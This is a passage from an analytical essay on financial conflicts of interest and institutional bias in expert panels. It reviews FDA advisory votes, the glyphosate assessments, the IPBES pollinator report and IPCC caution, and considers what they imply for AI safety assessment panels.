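The US Food and Drug Administration asks committees of outside experts whether to approve some drugs. It followed their advice in most cases between 2010 and 2021, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*.

In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006), Lurie and colleagues read the transcripts of 221 FDA advisory meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one adviser declared a financial tie, most often consulting fees or shares. The FDA very rarely made an adviser stand aside.

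The study compared votes at the 76 meetings that had a yes-or-no question about a particular drug. In 34 of these, everyone voted the same way, so the votes of advisers with and without company ties could not be distinguished. In the 23 usable meetings, advisers with a tie to any affected company were 1.10 times as likely as those without one to vote for the drug. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 1.03 to 1.17.

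The effect was clearest for advisers with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker (1.20), even though they might have been expected to vote against the drug. Ties to the maker itself had no clear effect, but only 11 meetings could be used to test for one. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may be a sign of general sympathy with the industry.

Lurie's team then recounted the votes without the tied advisers. The result became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but no drug's win or loss was reversed. The team came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure, so it had a motive to find a large effect. It nevertheless called the association weak, and Lurie still described it as "small" in testimony for CSPI (2024), another consumer group.

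A 2005 meeting outside their sample went differently. The committee was considering three painkillers suspected of causing heart problems. Advisers who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for the others. Without the advisers with ties, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three off the market.

Pham-Kanter (2014), *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers over 15 years. Advisers whose only financial ties were to the drug's maker had odds of voting in the maker's favor 1.49 times as high as advisers with no ties. If an adviser without ties votes in the maker's favor 60% of the time, this means about 69%. For advisers who sat on an advisory board for the maker alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high, or about 88% on the same assumption.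 Advisers with ties to both the maker and its competitors did not differ clearly from those with no ties.

*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) provides the broadest evidence, combining the results of earlier studies. In the table, a relative risk above 1 means that people with financial ties favoured the drug or device more often.

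| What people with ties produced | Sample | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical guidelines | 86 guidelines | 1.26 (0.93 to 1.69) |
| Advisory committee decisions | 629 reports | 1.20 (0.99 to 1.45) |
| Individual votes on committees | 17,816 votes | 1.14 (1.07 to 1.21) |
| Narrative reviews | 457 reviews | 1.20 (0.97 to 1.49) |
| Opinion pieces | 284 pieces | 2.62 (0.91 to 7.55) |

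Only the interval for individual votes excludes 1, the value for no difference. But all the estimates are in the same direction. Nejstgaard and colleagues also pooled the four types of document and got 1.26, with an interval of 1.09 to 1.44. They decided to pool only after seeing the data, so this result is less convincing than a planned one.

A bigger weakness is that Nejstgaard and colleagues rated 20 of the 21 studies as methodologically inadequate. Most compared documents about different drugs or different patients, so the experts with financial ties may have been assessing better drugs. Companies may also prefer to hire experts who already like their products. In that case, an adviser with ties would have voted the same way without the money, though appointing such people to a committee would still bias it.

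The AI assessments are most like narrative reviews, which Nejstgaard and colleagues define as literature reviews without a systematic search or clear rules for including studies. Their only result on professional interests comes from 12 guidelines on routine breast cancer screening. Those written with a radiologist on the team were about twice as likely to recommend it (ratio 2.10, confidence interval 0.92 to 4.77). This is weak evidence that specialists favour their own specialty, and it can't tell us how far AI safety researchers do.

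### How a tie can change votes but not results

The median meeting in Lurie's sample had nine committee members and four extra consultants. Suppose that four of these 13 people have ties, and that a tie raises the chance of a yes vote from 60% to 70%. AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened* reports that Kanter (who previously published as Pham-Kanter) has put the effect of a tie to the maker at about 10 percentage points.

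The four members with ties would cast 2.8 yes votes on average, compared with 2.4 without the ties. At least one vote would change in about a third of committees, but the result would change only if the drug would otherwise have fallen just short of seven votes. If all 13 members decided independently, a majority would back the drug 77% of the time without the ties and 84% of the time with them, so the ties would change about one result in 15.

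Real advisers hear the same presentations and often agree, so close votes are probably rarer than in this example. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reported that other researchers have also argued that conflicts of interest have little practical effect on results. The 2005 meeting shows that they can matter when many advisers have conflicts and the others are divided.

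When a panel negotiates a text by consensus, a few biased members can change the wording even if they would lose a vote. Suppose a draft says that safeguards "fail" and three of 40 members want "sometimes fail". In a vote they would lose 37 to 3 and the sentence would stay the same. In a negotiation shortly before a deadline, the other 37 may well accept the extra word because it looks harmless and they want to move on. The three can then do the same in the next paragraph.

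Consensus also lets the other members resist, since each can object to a softer wording. The net effect probably depends on which side cares more and has more time. The UN Panel works by broad consensus, so the drug studies are a poor guide to how much influence a few of its members have. They are also a poor guide to the International AI Safety Report, where Bengio has the final say, because none of the 21 studies in the medical review had data to compare a chair's influence with an ordinary member's.

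### Glyphosate: two panels, opposite conclusions

In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to be a cancer hazard. The two bodies had different rules, and would probably have disagreed to some extent even if the same experts had sat on both. Many people nevertheless blamed the membership of whichever panel they disagreed with.

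Under one rule, IARC relies on publicly available evidence. Pesticide makers have to test their products on animals and submit the results to regulators, who don't usually publish the full reports. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona and colleagues, 2017) says that EFSA therefore had the full reports on a larger set of mouse and rat studies, most of which found no increase in cancer, while IARC had summaries that other agencies had published.

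IARC and the EU assessors had the same studies of people, only some of which linked glyphosate to cancer. IARC called this "limited evidence" of cancer in humans, and the EU assessors thought it fell short even of that. The EU assessors considered the links weak and biologically implausible, partly because of the animal studies. Differences in access to animal studies could therefore change how the experts interpreted the same human studies.

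The panels also answered different questions. IARC asks whether something can cause cancer at all, while a regulator needs to know whether the doses people receive are safe. EFSA assessed glyphosate itself, whereas IARC also considered studies of the mixtures that farmers spray.

Experts disagree about how much these differences explain. Tarazona, who worked at EFSA, and his co-authors list the aims, the methods and the sources of evidence as the main factors. A workshop described in *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* (2022) concluded that neither the aims nor the mixtures were among the main reasons. Its participants put more weight on how the agencies judged the animal studies. EFSA did give an opinion on whether glyphosate is a cancer hazard, which gives some support to the workshop's conclusion about the aims.

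In an invented example, researchers give four groups of 50 mice no glyphosate, a low dose, a medium dose and a high dose, and 0, 1, 2 and 4 mice develop a tumour. A test for a trend across all four groups gives a probability of about 0.03 that chance alone would produce a pattern this strong, below the usual limit of 0.05. Comparing only the high-dose group with the untreated one gives about 0.12, above the limit. A panel that needs a significant result on only one of the tests finds an effect, and a panel that requires both does not.

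EFSA and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dismissed some positive trends partly because the direct comparisons were not significant. The workshop noted that under the EPA's own guidelines either a significant trend or a significant direct comparison is sufficient, and that requiring both makes a panel more likely to miss a real danger. EFSA's defenders would answer that the positive findings were inconsistent between sexes and studies and appeared only at extremely high doses.

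Each account favours the agency or approach that its authors prefer, and neither can isolate the effect of panel membership. An institution's rules on access to evidence apply whoever its experts are. But the experts must decide how much weight to give a positive trend, and different experts might have decided differently.

### The pollinator dispute

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) is modelled on the IPCC. It chose pollinators for one of its first assessments, while scientists were arguing about whether neonicotinoid insecticides were killing bees.

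In 2014 it emerged that two of the 62 selected experts worked for companies that make these insecticides. IPBES lists Christian Maus of Bayer and Helen Thompson of Syngenta as lead authors, both nominated by CropLife International, the pesticide makers' association. Thompson and nine others wrote the chapter on the causes of pollinator decline, which deals with pesticides.

Duperray, Hrabanski and Oubenal (2017), in *First thematic assessment on pollination*, report that many scientists saw the involvement of the two company experts as a conflict of interest that could discredit IPBES as a whole. Others thought the two would bring knowledge the other experts lacked, or help spread the findings inside their companies.

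IPBES's head, Anne Larigauderie, replied to the critics in *Pollinator assessment* (2015), a letter to *Nature*. IPBES kept both scientists as lead authors. Its member governments adopted a conflict-of-interest policy the same month, though the dispute may not have been the reason.

*Summary for policymakers of the assessment report* (Potts, Imperatriz-Fonseca and colleagues, 2016), the part that ministers were most likely to read, lists ten drafting authors. Maus and Thompson are not among them, but only two of the 42 lead authors are, so the company scientists' absence is weak evidence of a precaution.

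It is hard to say whether authors with company ties influenced the conclusions. The IPBES summary states that neonicotinoids harm pollinators in controlled experiments and that the few field studies conflict. The statement about field studies could reflect company influence, but an author with no company ties could have written the same. Duperray and colleagues argue that IPBES's procedures and its way of choosing experts toned down the controversy over pesticides. They may be right, but there was no second panel for comparison.

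Membership showed more clearly in the references. The University of Reading counted them for its submission to the REF, the UK's official evaluation of university research. The team of Simon Potts, the Reading professor who co-chaired the assessment, wrote 119 of its 3,625 sources, or 3%, and received 6% of the citations in the text. The share of sources is similar to that of the UN Panel, whose members wrote less than 5% of its sources, and Potts is a leading researcher in the field. But REF results affect how much public money a university gets, so an author's employer can gain financially when an assessment cites the author's work. None of the AI bodies lists this as an interest to declare.

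IDDRI, a French policy institute, complained that the early IPBES work lacked information on the social, economic and political choices behind biodiversity loss, despite plenty of research on them. Most of the pollinator assessment's authors were natural scientists, which may explain the gap better than company influence does. The Manushya Foundation made a similar complaint about the UN Panel's treatment of ownership and profit.

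### Do scientists lean towards caution?

The studies so far concern interests that could make a panel too kind to industry. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues proposed another source of error that needs no conflict of interest. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), they argue that scientists want more evidence for an alarming claim than for a reassuring one because their profession values restraint. They call this "erring on the side of least drama".

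Researchers have compared IPCC projections with what happened next. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer ice also shrank faster than the models had projected. Temperatures were roughly in line with projections, though the IPCC's first report, from 1990, had projected more warming than occurred.

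The IPCC's 2007 estimate of sea-level rise by 2100, 0.18 to 0.59 metres, is their best example of a group decision. Satellites had shown that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing faster than the models allowed. The panel couldn't model this reliably, so it left out any future acceleration of the ice and explained the omission. Individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres. In its 2021 report, the IPCC gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres if emissions stay very high, so the 2007 figure looks too low.

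Brysse and O'Reilly also interviewed researchers. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses about climate change were often more severe than what the IPCC published. He attributed this to the fear of "crying wolf". NASA had warned of an Arctic ozone hole in 1992, and newspapers attacked the agency when a warm winter prevented one.

Brysse and colleagues suggest, based on the ice-sheet case, that the tendency toward less alarming conclusions may be stronger in groups than in individuals. A group that has to agree usually drops extreme views in both directions, but they argue that it drops the alarming ones more readily, so its errors don't cancel out.

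Brysse and colleagues' argument that caution leads scientists to underestimate climate change is plausible but rests on few cases. Several of the comparisons use the same data, and a model can underestimate melting because it leaves out some of the physics, not because the scientists using it are cautious. The IPCC has also overstated climate change, as in its claim about how soon Himalayan glaciers would disappear, though that mistake was not in the volumes on physical science, which Brysse and colleagues concentrate on. They did not measure caution separately from the errors it was meant to explain.

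### Which findings apply to AI

The drug studies give some reason to expect a modest bias among academics who take money from AI companies. But they don't measure the effect of appointing company employees, such as the seven on the UN Panel. The industry representative on an FDA committee has no vote, and Lurie and colleagues left these representatives out. A salary is usually a stronger tie than a consulting fee, so the bias among these employees could be larger than any of the averages in the medical review.

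Pham-Kanter's reassuring result about advisers with ties to several companies may not apply to AI either. One company's approved drug can take sales from another's, so an adviser paid by both has mixed incentives. AI companies also compete, but many of them would benefit from the same finding, for example that voluntary commitments work well. An academic with grants from three of them might have three reasons to agree with it. Lurie's unexpected result, that advisers with ties to competitors still favoured the drug, is consistent with this concern.

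It is also unclear whether AI panels can exclude experts with ties as easily as drug committees can. The FDA lets some of these experts take part when its need for them outweighs the conflict, according to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*. The Searle Civil Justice Institute, at a US law school, points out that the qualifications that make experts useful also attract company money. Lurie and colleagues in effect argue that the FDA could try harder, since seven of its 16 committees kept the rate of ties to 20% or less.

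A strict ban on panel members with ties to AI companies would exclude more of the needed expertise on some subjects than on others. Economists without such ties can write about jobs, but few people outside the companies have seen how the newest models behave before release. Under a ban, the panel could still question company staff, as IARC does with its invited specialists.

Civil-society groups' funding needs checking too. In Lurie's sample, patient groups mentioned their organisation's financial ties in 44 public testimonies, and in 32 of those they acknowledged money from a company that the meeting could affect. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) write in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA still pays less attention to such ties than to those of its scientists. The International AI Safety Report doesn't list the funders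 of its civil-society reviewers.

The glyphosate dispute applies most directly to AI, because AI companies also hold much of the evidence on their own products. Bengio's writers can't use confidential tests, but a regulator with the power to demand company documents could see every test. The two could then disagree about the same model even if their experts were equally honest, and neither could fully explain why to the public. The unpublished evidence on glyphosate was more reassuring than the public evidence, but nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the same is true of theirs.

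The theory of least drama applies only partly to AI. Climate scientists were attacked mostly for exaggerating, whereas AI researchers are accused of both hype and complacency. The UN Panel's consensus text is also more alarming about loss of control than Bengio's Report, the opposite of what Brysse and colleagues' argument implies. The theory fits better with forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Bengio and many other experts misjudged o3, for example, but they did so as individuals, so their mistake can't show that negotiating a text makes such mistakes worse.
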